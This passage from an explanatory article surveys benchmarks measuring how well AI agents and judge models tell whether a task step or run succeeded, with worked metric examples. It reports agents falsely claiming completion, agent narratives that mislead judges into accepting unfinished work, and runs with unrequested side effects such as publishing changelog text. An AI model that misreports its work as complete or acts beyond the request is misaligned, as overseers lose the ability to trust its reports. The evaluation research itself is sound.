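# How reliably AI agents judge whether a task step is complete, and why people still check

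## What does an agent decide when it calls a step complete, and how is that decision scored?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly observes and acts, either in software or in the physical world. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a dental appointment for Thursday afternoon, save the confirmation as a file, and email the file to their partner. A person would hardly notice the small checks along the way, but an agent that works through screenshots has to infer the result of each step from an image. After it clicks "Confirm", it receives a new screenshot and must judge from it whether a booking now exists.

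*ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues), a benchmark of over 200 phone tasks, runs its agents in a loop typical of the field. The software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction and a record of earlier actions. The model returns one action, such as a click, a swipe or some typed text. The software carries out the action and takes the next screenshot. The loop repeats until the model outputs a special "complete" action or reaches ProBench's limit of 15 steps. Each action is a step. A sub-task is a group of steps with a result of its own, such as a saved file. The trajectory is the full record of a run's instruction, observations, actions and any written reasoning.

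After each new screenshot, the agent can continue, retry, stop, or ask a person for help. It can ask only if its designers gave it a way to, and the ProBench action list includes an action for waiting but none for asking. Often the agent doesn't check whether a step is complete as a separate action. If it moves on from a booking to open the mail program, it has treated the booking as done, whether or not it wrote anything about it.

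Agents can signal completion too early or fail to signal it when they have finished. One small model that Yang and colleagues tested never issued the completion signal, even after doing a task correctly, and they attribute this to a lack of such examples in its training. Another model, asked to filter New York apartments to three bedrooms, applied the filter but did not recognize that it had done so, and kept clicking the filter button until the run failed. ProBench therefore sorts runs into three outcomes: success, failure (the agent signals completion but has not met the requirements) and uncompleted (the steps run out with no signal). Only the runs marked "failure" contain a false success report, meaning that the agent says a task is complete when the state of the system shows otherwise.

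### Four things "complete" can mean

**Did the action take effect?** A click on "Confirm" may miss the button. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could tell if an action had taken effect by showing it the screen before the action, the action, and the screen after it. In the failed cases, the two screens were identical. Real failures are often less clear-cut, because a misplaced click may well change the screen in the wrong way.

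**Did the agent achieve the sub-task?** An agent can fail a sub-task even when every click works. For example, it may end on a page headed "Review your booking" without having booked anything.

**Did it achieve the whole task?** The booking, the file and the email must all be right, and they must belong together. The last screen may not show whether this is so. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent is told to buy the cheapest wireless mouse. Whether it sorts by price or picks a mouse at random, it finishes on a purchase page showing a wireless mouse. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a 115-step recording across two graphics programs, in which a pentagon appears where the instruction asked for a triangle. The recolouring and the export then go as requested, so the finished logo looks fine unless the viewer remembers that the instruction asked for a triangle.

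The agent might have reached the goal in an unacceptable way, for example by cancelling another appointment to free the slot. Lù and colleagues call it a "bad side effect" when a run reaches the goal but causes harm, risk or unwanted consequences. In one of their cases, the run also published changelog text that nobody had asked for. They distinguish this from a "critical mistake", where the agent misses the main objective, and a "misunderstanding", where it follows a plausible but wrong reading of the request.

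The label on a run depends on the scoring rules as well as on what the agent did. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) scores process and outcome separately, because an agent can work well and still not give the user the result they wanted. For example, an agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall, with no password, can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The test for outcome is "would a reasonable user consider the task done?", which allows rounding $5.95 to $6 but not adding a warranty the user didn't request. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it through the environment, even when the answer is correct.

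### Who gives the verdict

A verifier is any model, program or combination of them that judges whether a step, sub-task or task succeeded. Rosset and colleagues write it as a function V(g, τ), where g is the goal and τ is the trajectory, a sequence of screenshots s and actions a (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_T, s_T). In the simplest case, the function returns 0 or 1.

In self-verification, the model that did the work also judges whether the step is complete. It has its own history to draw on, and during the run it can also check the result directly, for example by opening the Sent folder to see whether the email went out.

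A judge is a model that reads the trajectory without access to the machine, so it cannot check the Sent folder if the agent never opened it. What the judge reads varies between experiments. Sun and colleagues gave their judges the last five screenshots plus the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and no tools. Lù and colleagues gave some judges the full recording at once and let others search it with coding tools.

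A program can instead check the state of the system, for instance by querying the mailbox for a message to the right address with the right attachment. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes what several such programs check. The one for OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, inspects the final state of the virtual machine and its applications. WorkArena's looks up records and fields in ServiceNow, a business platform, and WebArena's combines checks on answer text, web addresses and page state. Such programs give the same result every time, but someone has to write one for each task, and nobody can write a good one for a task like designing a nice logo.

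### Scoring the verdicts

Researchers score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as true. People or task-specific programs supply these labels. Each case then falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Work succeeded | true acceptance (TA) | false rejection (FR) |
| Work failed | false acceptance (FA) | true rejection (TR) |

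Suppose 90 of 100 steps succeed and 10 fail. One verifier accepts all 100. Another rejects 7 of the 10 failed steps but also wrongly rejects 9 good ones.

| Measure | Formula | Accepts everything | Catches 7 of 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TA + TR) / all cases | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Precision | TA / (TA + FA) | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Recall | TA / (TA + FR) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
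| Failure recall | TR / (TR + FA) | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| False acceptance rate | FA / (FA + TR) | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + failure recall) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Precision, failure as positive class | TR / (TR + FR) | undefined | 0.44 |
| F1, failure as positive class | 2TR / (2TR + FA + FR) | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Precision is the share of accepted cases that truly succeeded, recall is the share of true successes that the verifier accepted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The verifier that accepts everything scores higher than the other on both F1 (0.95 to 0.93) and accuracy. But it catches no failures, so an agent that relied on it would behave exactly like an agent with no check.

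Precision, recall and F1 all need a "positive" class, and the first four rows of the table either treat success as positive or are dominated by it. If failure is the positive class instead, the ranking of the two verifiers reverses. The accept-everything verifier's F1 drops to 0 (its precision is 0 divided by 0, since it never reports a failure), while the other verifier scores 0.54. Even so, 9 of the 16 failures it reported were false alarms.

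The 90-to-10 split is close to what is found in practice. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, had people label every step in a set of computer-use runs. Only about 500 of roughly 5,000 labels marked an error, so they compute step-level F1 with errors as the positive class. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats success as positive, but it scores whole runs that split 53 to 47, so the choice matters much less. Readers comparing F1 scores across papers need to check which convention each one uses. The same applies to "false positive", which means accepting bad work when success is the positive class and flagging good work when error is.

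Another weakness of precision is that it changes with the share of successes in the sample, even if the verifier behaves the same way. The second verifier in the table accepts 90% of good steps and 30% of bad ones, and its precision is 0.96. With equal numbers of good and bad steps, its precision would fall to 0.75. Wornow and colleagues used three failed cases for every successful one in their test of whether an action took effect, and on that mix the same verifier would score 0.50. *CUA-Universe* (2026) handles a related problem by reweighting. For each of 16 applications, its annotators re-scored 30 runs that the judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected, so the paper had to scale the counts to match how often accepted and rejected runs actually occur.

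Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, so a verifier that always returns the same answer scores 0.50 whatever the mix of successes and failures. Such a verifier can still have high raw accuracy. On Sun and colleagues' hard set, where 70% of runs failed, a judge that always answers "fail" would match the raw accuracy of the best of the 27 models they tested. Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a verifier tends to make. A verifier with recall of 0.95 and failure recall of 0.45 scores 0.70, as does one with those figures reversed, but the first accepts most bad work and the second rejects most good work.

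Some verifiers return a score, say from 0 to 100, and leave it to the user to choose a cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such scores rank cases:

AUROC = P(score of a random success > score of a random failure) + ½ P(tie)

A perfect ranking gets an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. A verifier with an AUROC of 1 can still accept everything if all its scores lie above the cut-off. When Sun and colleagues asked models to grade the quality of successful runs, the models were better at ranking the runs than at assigning the correct grades.

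Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each party gives each answer. The accept-everything verifier agrees with the labels on 90% of steps, but chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. The verifier that catches 7 failures has a kappa of 0.47. Two AI models that Dong and colleagues used as annotators agreed on 92.7% of runs, with a kappa of 0.71. The judge in *CUA-Universe* agreed with people on 97.0%, with a kappa of 0.94. The raw figures are only about four points apart, but the kappas differ much more because chance agreement is about 75% for the two models and about 50% for the judge. It is higher for the two models because most of the runs in the audit by Dong and colleagues were genuine failures.

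### When the reference label is wrong

All of these measures depend on the label being correct. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and concluded that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 10.7% of the runs the checker had rejected valid work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One task, for example, was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. They did not audit recorded successes, so the figure leaves out any runs wrongly marked as successful.

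A checker can wrongly fail an agent over one small part of a task. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer-service case in which the agent had to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of the customer's other upcoming flights. Those flights cost $402 and $306. The agent left the database in the correct state and reported the correct total of $708, but the official verdict was failure because the checker required the text "1628" in the reply.

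Checkers can also be too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that on WebArena tasks whose right answer is "N/A", the model that grades replies accepted an empty reply. In simulated robotics, *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) found checkers that gave credit for ringing a bell when the gripper had stopped above it. Another checker rejected a stapler that lay on the mat as instructed, because of an angle requirement that the instruction never mentioned. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an analysis of 413 robot episodes that one strong agent failed. The analysis attributed 98 of those failures to success criteria that the instruction left out or contradicted.

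Testing an evaluator against a known solution does not always reveal its errors. In the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), the evaluator and the reference solver came from the same function and shared its mistake, so the self-check passed. The error surfaced only when three independent agents all gave the same physically correct answer and the evaluator marked it wrong.

Human labels can also be wrong. The annotators in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* agreed on 88.4% of paired verdicts before they discussed the rest. Rosset and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.57 between their annotators' outcome verdicts. After seeing an automatic verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of those verdicts, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. One annotator described giving credit to an agent that had found a list of neighbourhood maps but never passed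 it on to the user. The annotators may have made some of the changes only because the verifier's reasoning sounded confident. But Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 runs that annotators had labelled successful for an older benchmark, AgentRewardBench, and judged 8 of them to be failures. If people tend to miss failures, a lenient verifier will look more accurate than it is, and some of a strict verifier's correct rejections will be counted as false ones.

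Benchmark builders can make their labels more trustworthy by dropping doubtful cases, but this also makes the test less like real work, where such cases keep turning up. Lù and colleagues started with 850 recordings as candidate successes and excluded 327 because reviewers' concerns about them could not be resolved. Wan and colleagues deliberately kept runs whose screenshots did not clearly show the outcome. A human expert reached an F1 of only 82% against their labels, so a verifier's score on that benchmark should be compared with 82%, not 100%. For such runs, the right answer may be to abstain by saying that the evidence does not settle the matter. Dong and colleagues allowed the label "unclear" and used it for 3.3% of runs. Lù and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error, which is a sensible way to stop judges from skipping hard items but scores an honest "can't tell" the same as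 a wrong answer.

### Judging someone else's run

Most experiments score a model on runs it did not produce. The "self-validation" tests by Wornow and colleagues use recordings of people doing the tasks, with some cut short at a random point to serve as unfinished runs. AgentHorizon also uses recordings made by people, and its failures come from pairing a recording with the instruction for a closely related task. This allows a fair comparison, since every model judges the same material, but it is only indirect evidence of how well an agent verifies its own work.

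A model's score at judging other agents' runs could be too high or too low as an estimate of how well it checks its own work. It could be too high because an agent usually tries to fix any error it notices before it declares the task complete, so the errors that remain are mostly ones it missed. The model has had no chance to remove the errors it can notice from another agent's run, so it may easily spot many of them while still missing its own. The score could be too low because the acting model can reload the page or open the saved file before it answers, while a model judging another agent's run has only the record. Measuring self-checking directly requires the same model to do the task and give the verdict, with a reference label that comes from somewhere other than its own account.

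## How well do models judge single steps?

A single action is the smallest thing a verifier can judge, and in 2024 GPT-4 seemed able to judge one quite well. Wornow and colleagues were building ECLAIR, a system that uses GPT-4 to do office work in a browser, and they wanted it to detect its own errors so that people would have less to check. They took 30 tasks that an earlier GPT-4 agent had failed from WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of ordinary websites. The tasks came from two of its sites, GitLab (for software developers) and Adobe Magento (for running an online shop). People then did the tasks, recorded their screens and wrote a step-by-step guide to each one.

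GPT-4 judged pieces of these recordings in four tests. The positive examples were genuine, and the researchers made the negative ones by altering or rearranging the recordings.

| Test | What GPT-4 had to decide | Negative examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuation | Did the action take effect? | Identical screens before and after the action | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Integrity constraint | Is the next action possible on this screen? | A random earlier screen | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
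| Workflow completion | Did the recording reach the goal? | Recordings that stop at a random point | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Workflow trajectory | Did the recording follow the written guide exactly? | Recordings with shuffled or missing frames | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The actuation test had three failed actions for every successful one. A typical failure would be typing while the cursor is outside any text field, so nothing happens.

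An "integrity constraint", a term from databases, here means a condition that must hold before an action can work, such as a button being visible and enabled before anyone can click it. Wornow and colleagues wrote such conditions for every action and paired them with either the screen on which the person took the action or a random earlier screen. GPT-4 had to judge whether the condition held. Its recall was 0.36, meaning that it wrongly judged the condition unmet on 64% of the screens where a person went on to take the action. The researchers suggest that still images hide clues such as a blinking cursor. Some of the earlier screens may also have been wrongly labeled as not meeting the condition, since a menu button often appears on every page of a site. That could lower precision but not recall, which depends only on the screens where the person took the action.

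Their own conclusion was that the models of the time could not monitor themselves well enough for use in companies.

### What the actuation score leaves out

The actuation result looks even better as a false acceptance rate, which the three-to-one mix makes it possible to work out. Let n be the number of successful actions, so that there are 3n failed ones. GPT-4 accepted 0.85n of the successes, and these made up 95% of everything it accepted:

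0.85n / (0.85n + FA) = 0.95, so FA ≈ 0.045n

False acceptance rate = 0.045n / 3n ≈ 0.015

So GPT-4 accepted only about 1.5% of the failed actions. (The figure is approximate, because the published precision and recall are rounded averages over the 30 tasks.)

The 1.5% figure is a poor guide to how an agent will perform at work. A few lines of ordinary code could detect two identical screens without a model. In real work, a click may land one row too low and open another customer's order, or a form may reload with a small red message beside one field. To catch such failures, a verifier has to know what the right screen would have looked like, and the test didn't measure that.

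The 15% false rejection rate probably carries over better, because the positive examples were real actions that had worked. Suppose 90 of 100 actions work. GPT-4 would wrongly reject 13 or 14 of them, so even if it caught all 10 failures, most of its rejections would be wrong. If the agent repeats rejected actions, it might place the same order twice.

The two tests on whole recordings have a similar weakness. A recording cut off at a random point often ends in the middle of something, such as on a half-filled form, whereas a failed agent may well carry on to a page that looks like the end. Shuffling frames can produce an impossible sequence, such as a confirmation page before the form, but an agent that skips a step leaves a coherent record with one step missing.

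The same group soon repeated the whole-recording tests on a larger scale in *WONDERBREAD* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024). They collected 2,928 recordings of people doing 598 WebArena tasks and tested models on 162 of those tasks. They told participants to rehearse first and to start again if they made a mistake, so the recordings contain no natural errors and the negative examples again had to be artificial.

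| Test | Model | Written guide included | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | GPT-4 | yes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Completion | GPT-4 | no | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Completion | Gemini Pro 1 | yes | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Completion | Gemini Pro 1 | no | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Completion | Claude 3 Sonnet | yes | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Completion | Claude 3 Sonnet | no | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
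| Trajectory | GPT-4 | yes | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Trajectory | Gemini Pro 1 | yes | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

GPT-4 still scored well at judging completion. The written guide helped it but made Claude 3 Sonnet do worse. Gemini Pro 1 was nearly always right when it accepted a recording as complete, but it accepted only a quarter of the complete ones.

Surprisingly, GPT-4 scored 0.85 on the trajectory test in the ECLAIR experiment but 0.27 here, although the researchers made the negatives in the same two ways, by shuffling or deleting frames. Recall changed the most. GPT-4 accepted 83% of the recordings that followed their guide in the first experiment and 18% in the second. The cause is unclear, but GPT-4 may have interpreted the word "exactly" more literally with the new guides and rejected recordings for small differences. A score that changes this much between two similar tests by the same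 group depends heavily on the set-up, so the 0.85 is weak evidence that GPT-4 could check whether someone had followed instructions.

### Steps from real agent runs

Newer benchmarks have people label steps from agent runs, so the errors are ones that agents actually make. *CUARewardBench* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent Team, contains 346 labeled steps, 182 good and 164 bad. The steps come from runs by seven agents on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP.

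Here a step is correct if it makes success more likely:

P(success after the step) > P(success before the step)

A bad step makes success less likely and forces the agent to do extra work to repair the damage. Judging whether a step is bad is harder than judging whether an action took effect, because a click can work and still set the wrong option. The annotators left out most redundant steps, which do little harm and are hard to identify reliably. They looked for the most important steps, which were good ones that advance the task a lot without being obvious choices and bad ones that do serious damage while looking reasonable. Models would probably score higher on a random sample of steps, but these are the errors an agent most needs a check for.

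The team tested seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), six of them with two prompts. One prompt included the run only up to the step being judged, and the other included the whole run. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Run so far: good steps accepted | Run so far: bad steps caught | Whole run: good steps accepted | Whole run: bad steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8 | 50.0 | 67.0 | 43.3 |
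| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.8 | 41.5 | 67.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.0 | 34.8 | 85.2 | 33.5 |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 89.0 | 44.5 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 67.0 | 59.1 | 86.8 | 26.2 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.4 | 50.6 | 89.0 | 26.8 |

GLM-4.5V had the highest accuracy of any single model, 67.9%, when given the run so far. Accepting every step would have scored 52.6%. The model recognized most good steps but accepted 55.5% of the bad ones. When given the whole run, it rejected many more bad steps but also many more good ones. Its balanced accuracy stayed at about 67%, so it was stricter but no better at telling good steps from bad.

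According to the team, judges are generally stricter when they see the whole run, because a step that looks fine at the time may turn out to be harmful later. Their results support this for only two of the six models. The other four caught fewer bad steps with the whole run, and the two GUI-Owl models, which their developers trained to operate computers, caught only about a quarter. The prompts also differ in more than how much of the run the judge sees, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of hindsight. An agent in the middle of a task has no hindsight, so the columns for the run so far are closer to its position. In those columns, no model caught more than 59.1% of the bad steps.

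The team also tried combining three judges, made from two models and two prompts, and counting a verdict only if all three agreed. When this ensemble accepted a step, it was right 81.7% of the time, and when it rejected one, it was right 85.1% of the time. The published rates imply that it abstained on 190 of the 346 steps. Of the 164 bad steps, it rejected 40, accepted 20 and left 104 undecided. This may be acceptable for choosing training data, since there are always more runs to choose from, but an agent in the middle of a task still has to handle the undecided steps.

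To see why judges go wrong, the team examined 53 incorrect verdicts by GLM-4.5V on whole runs. They attributed 19 to faulty reasoning, 16 to misreading the screen, 9 to misunderstanding the action and 8 to missing knowledge of the software. In one case, the agent had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge didn't notice. In another, the user wanted larger text, but the agent magnified the whole screen instead. Only one error depended on evidence that no screenshot could show, the size of a compressed image file.

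Wan and colleagues cover ordinary steps as well as crucial ones. Their benchmark, CUAStepBench, contains 5,634 individually labeled steps from 278 runs across 177 applications on phones, desktops and the web. In the scores below, recall is the share of wrong steps that a judge caught, and precision is the share of its error reports that were right.

| Judge | Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
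|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Gemini 3.0 Flash | 48.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 44.5 | 33.1 | 38.0 |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 49.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4 | 20.4 | 27.3 |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7 | 12.6 | 21.2 |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

The best system missed 57% of the wrong steps, and slightly more than half of its error reports were false alarms. Good steps are so common that it wrongly flagged only 4 or 5% of them. A program that flagged every step as an error would have an F1 of about 16%, slightly above the lowest score in the table. But CUAJudge and OS-Themis don't normally judge steps, so Wan and colleagues had to give them a prompt written for SeekJudge, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

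These scores may be too pessimistic. The benchmark favours unclear runs, so judges would probably do better on everyday work. The strongest judge of whole runs in the comparison, GPT-5.5 working through the coding tool Codex, gave no verdicts on steps, so the test doesn't show how well it would have judged them. The human expert who judged the whole runs has no step-level score either, which makes it hard to say how far 45.7% is from the best achievable. However, SeekJudge had an advantage over an agent checking its latest action, because it could see the whole run.

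Researchers want step verdicts for training as well as for checking. In reinforcement learning, an agent practises a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high reward. A judge's scores can serve as that reward. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), for example, tests its step judgments on both of these benchmarks and also uses them to train a computer-use agent. Wan and colleagues used their step scores as rewards in two ways. When they added the average step score to the reward for a whole run, one agent's success on unseen presentation-editing tasks rose from 33.6% to 38.8%. When they also rewarded each step by its own score, the effect ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 10, depending on the application. One explanation is that errors in the step scores partly cancel out over a run, while a single score is too unreliable to show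 which action deserves the credit. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, such as the way the training method handles step rewards.

None of this helps if the action can't be undone. A model then has to judge the action before it is taken, which GPT-4 did poorly in the integrity-constraint test. A newer benchmark, OS-Critic Bench, tests this kind of judgment with 738 labelled actions that an agent might take but that haven't been executed.

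### When a robot has to decide whether to retry

In robotics, a verdict on one stage of a task has physical consequences. Suppose a robot arm must pick up a peg and then push it into a hole. If the verifier accepts a failed grasp, the arm moves on with an empty gripper. If it rejects a good grasp, the arm may open the gripper to try again and drop the peg.

Many systems use a general vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) to judge whether a step is complete. In *MotorMind* (2026), for example, the model receives images from a fixed camera and from one on the robot's wrist, along with the subgoal and a success criterion. It must return 1 if the robot has met both and 0 otherwise, with no explanation and no option to report that the images are inconclusive.

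*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable such verdicts are. Thirteen models each watched 2,197 finished attempts at manipulation by robot arms and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The attempts came from 14 public datasets, and some were short actions such as a grasp, a twist or a push. The study kept the original researchers' outcome labels, with 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, for instance when a peg stopped just short of its hole.

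The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. With equal numbers of successes and failures, that is roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, scored 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. Scores varied widely between datasets. Gemma scored 0.95 on one set of real-robot recordings, but no model scored above 0.60 on a dataset of assembly work, where success can depend on whether a small part is fully seated.

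Navasardyan and colleagues explain this by the kind of evidence each verdict needs. Models do well when they can see that an object has moved to the right place, and badly when the outcome depends on physical contact. This explanation fits the scores, but the researchers could not test it directly because they did not label every attempt by the kind of evidence it required. They also suggest that the assembly tasks may demand special knowledge or involve objects too small to see well.

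Object size seems to be only part of the problem. In a follow-up experiment, Gemini first marked the part of the image that would settle the outcome and then judged a version cropped to that area. This corrected 223 errors but introduced 160 new ones, and mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. On the assembly dataset, accuracy was still only 0.591, up from 0.567. A majority vote among the three best models didn't solve the problem either, scoring 0.78 overall and 0.55 on assembly.

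The researchers often found the crucial doubt in Gemma's written reasoning, yet the model still accepted the attempt. In one case the reasoning included the question of whether a toy was inside a drawer or just at the opening, but Gemma passed the attempt without resolving it. In another it reported an apple in a bowl that was visibly empty. They conclude that models tend to answer "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. That is plausible, but they examined a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure, and they acknowledge that this part of the work has no statistical support. The bias isn't universal either, since two of the thirteen models answered "failure" to almost everything.

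The published score for one of those two, RoboFAC-7B, is misleading. Its developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample of 60 attempts from the same source, it labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. A robot relying on it would retry almost every stage that had already worked.

RoboFAC-7B is one of five models in the comparison that were trained specifically to detect robot failures. All five scored below the general models they started from, though two did so only by a tiny margin. Chen (2026) reports a similar pattern in *RoboJev* for a detector trained on 52,598 robot recordings. The detector reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings of a robot model it had trained on. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, its AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.900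 for the base model without the extra training. A detector's high score is therefore good evidence only for robots and tasks like those in its training data.

Similarly, in *CUARewardBench*, a computer-use judge trained on 860 runs of 43 Chrome tasks was slightly less accurate on individual steps than its base model, 54.9% against 55.8%. SeekJudge-9B may be an exception. It was trained on runs of 10,905 tasks in 1,473 applications and websites, and its step-level F1 was about 11 points higher than that of an untrained model in the same framework. But the untrained model was older, so some of the gain may have come from a better base model rather than from training.

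## How well do models judge whether a finished run succeeded?

A judge that reads a finished run can see how each step turned out, but it has to compare a long record with every part of the instruction. Judges did this poorly in 2025. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve judges against expert labels for 1,302 runs by web agents. The most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. It accepted 83.1% of the runs that had succeeded.

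The same judge had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena's business software but only 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where agents have to interpret images. Some of that gap may come from how often the agents succeeded, since precision rises with the share of successes.

The programs that these benchmarks normally use as checkers had higher precision, at 83.8%, but they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. Judges were much worse at identifying side effects than at judging success. When a judge built on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

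### OSReward

Sun and colleagues built OSReward to test judges because earlier tests each covered a single platform and reused existing tasks or runs, some with labels from faulty checkers. They prepared about 1,500 instructions for the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, of which about 800 passed a check by other annotators. Agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families then attempted those 800 or so tasks, taking up to 100 steps on each.

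An automatic filter removed runs ruined by outside problems, such as a frozen machine or a website that blocked bots. Three annotators independently read each of the remaining 1,128 runs from start to finish, and all three agreed on 75% of them. Pairs of senior reviewers settled the others. The team also dropped 109 runs with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures.

All 27 models tested received the same prompt, the last five screenshots, and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The prompt included a warning that the agent might wrongly claim success in this text, and that a listed action might not have worked. The table shows results for four of the models, in percent.

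| Judge | Test set | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | full | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | full | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (cheaper, closed) | full | 87.0 | 96.6 | 79.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | full | 85.8 | 95.2 | 78.6 | 86.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | hard | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
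| GPT-5.5 | hard | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | hard | 57.0 | 86.0 | 44.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | hard | 58.5 | 91.9 | 43.9 | 67.9 |

On the full set, Claude Opus 4.8 judged about nine in ten runs correctly. Its recall figures imply a precision of about 0.86 and an F1 of about 0.89. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was less than three percentage points lower, but it marked a fifth of the failed runs as successful, compared with a ninth for Claude.

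### The hard set

The hard set is a part of the full set, 284 runs that Sun and colleagues drew mostly from those on which the annotators had disagreed. Senior reviewers checked each one again. The team deliberately raised the share of failures to 70%, so the set has about 86 successes and 198 failures. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 60 of the successes and about 60 of the failures:

Precision = 60 / (60 + 60) = 0.50

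F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.70 / (0.50 + 0.70) ≈ 0.58

When Claude, the best judge, accepted a run from this set, it was as likely to be wrong as right. A program that always answers "fail" would match its accuracy. With success as the positive class, that program would have an F1 of 0, and one that accepts everything would have an F1 of 0.46. With failure as the positive class, always answering "fail" gives an F1 of 0.82, higher than Claude's 0.76. Balanced accuracy is a better guide to how much Claude adds. Claude scores 69.7%, while any constant answer scores 50%.

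These hard runs account for most of the errors on the full set. Claude made about 105 errors, about 86 of them on hard runs, so it was wrong on fewer than 3% of the other 735. GPT-4o, a much older model, was also wrong on only about 3% of those, but its accuracy on the hard runs was 39.4%. Many models can therefore judge most finished runs almost perfectly, and the differences between them show up on the runs that people also find difficult. The annotators could read the whole run while the judges had only five screenshots, so the difficulty people had with these runs doesn't fully explain the judges' errors.

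Accuracy on the hard set also understates how well lenient judges tell good runs from bad, because 70% of the runs were failures and stricter judges catch more of those. Qwen3.5-397B trailed the stricter GPT-5.5 by almost 9 points in accuracy, but its balanced accuracy was one point higher. That one-point difference means little, since with only 86 successes, balanced accuracy could easily shift by several points by chance.

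### Why judges accept failed runs

Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. The most common error was accepting a task that the agent had left incomplete, which made up two thirds of all wrong verdicts. On the hard set, one open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-30B, caught only 1.5% of the failures.

Sun and colleagues describe several runs that misled judges. In one, the agent had to run a command to list the changes to some code. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's own account made the task look finished. In another, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file. The formula returned zero, even though the source cells on the screen contained other values. A third agent recommended a documentary as recently popular, although the page dated it to 2017.

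In the paper, 23 of the 27 models were more likely to accept a failed run than to reject a successful one. The paper also says that accepting incomplete work is the leading error of every judge and makes up at least 48% of its mistakes, but its recall figures for GPT-5.2 contradict this. GPT-5.2 accepted 73.0% of the successes and caught 92.2% of the failures, which means about 119 wrong rejections and only 45 wrong acceptances.

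To find the cause, the team removed or changed parts of the input and counted how many verdicts flipped.

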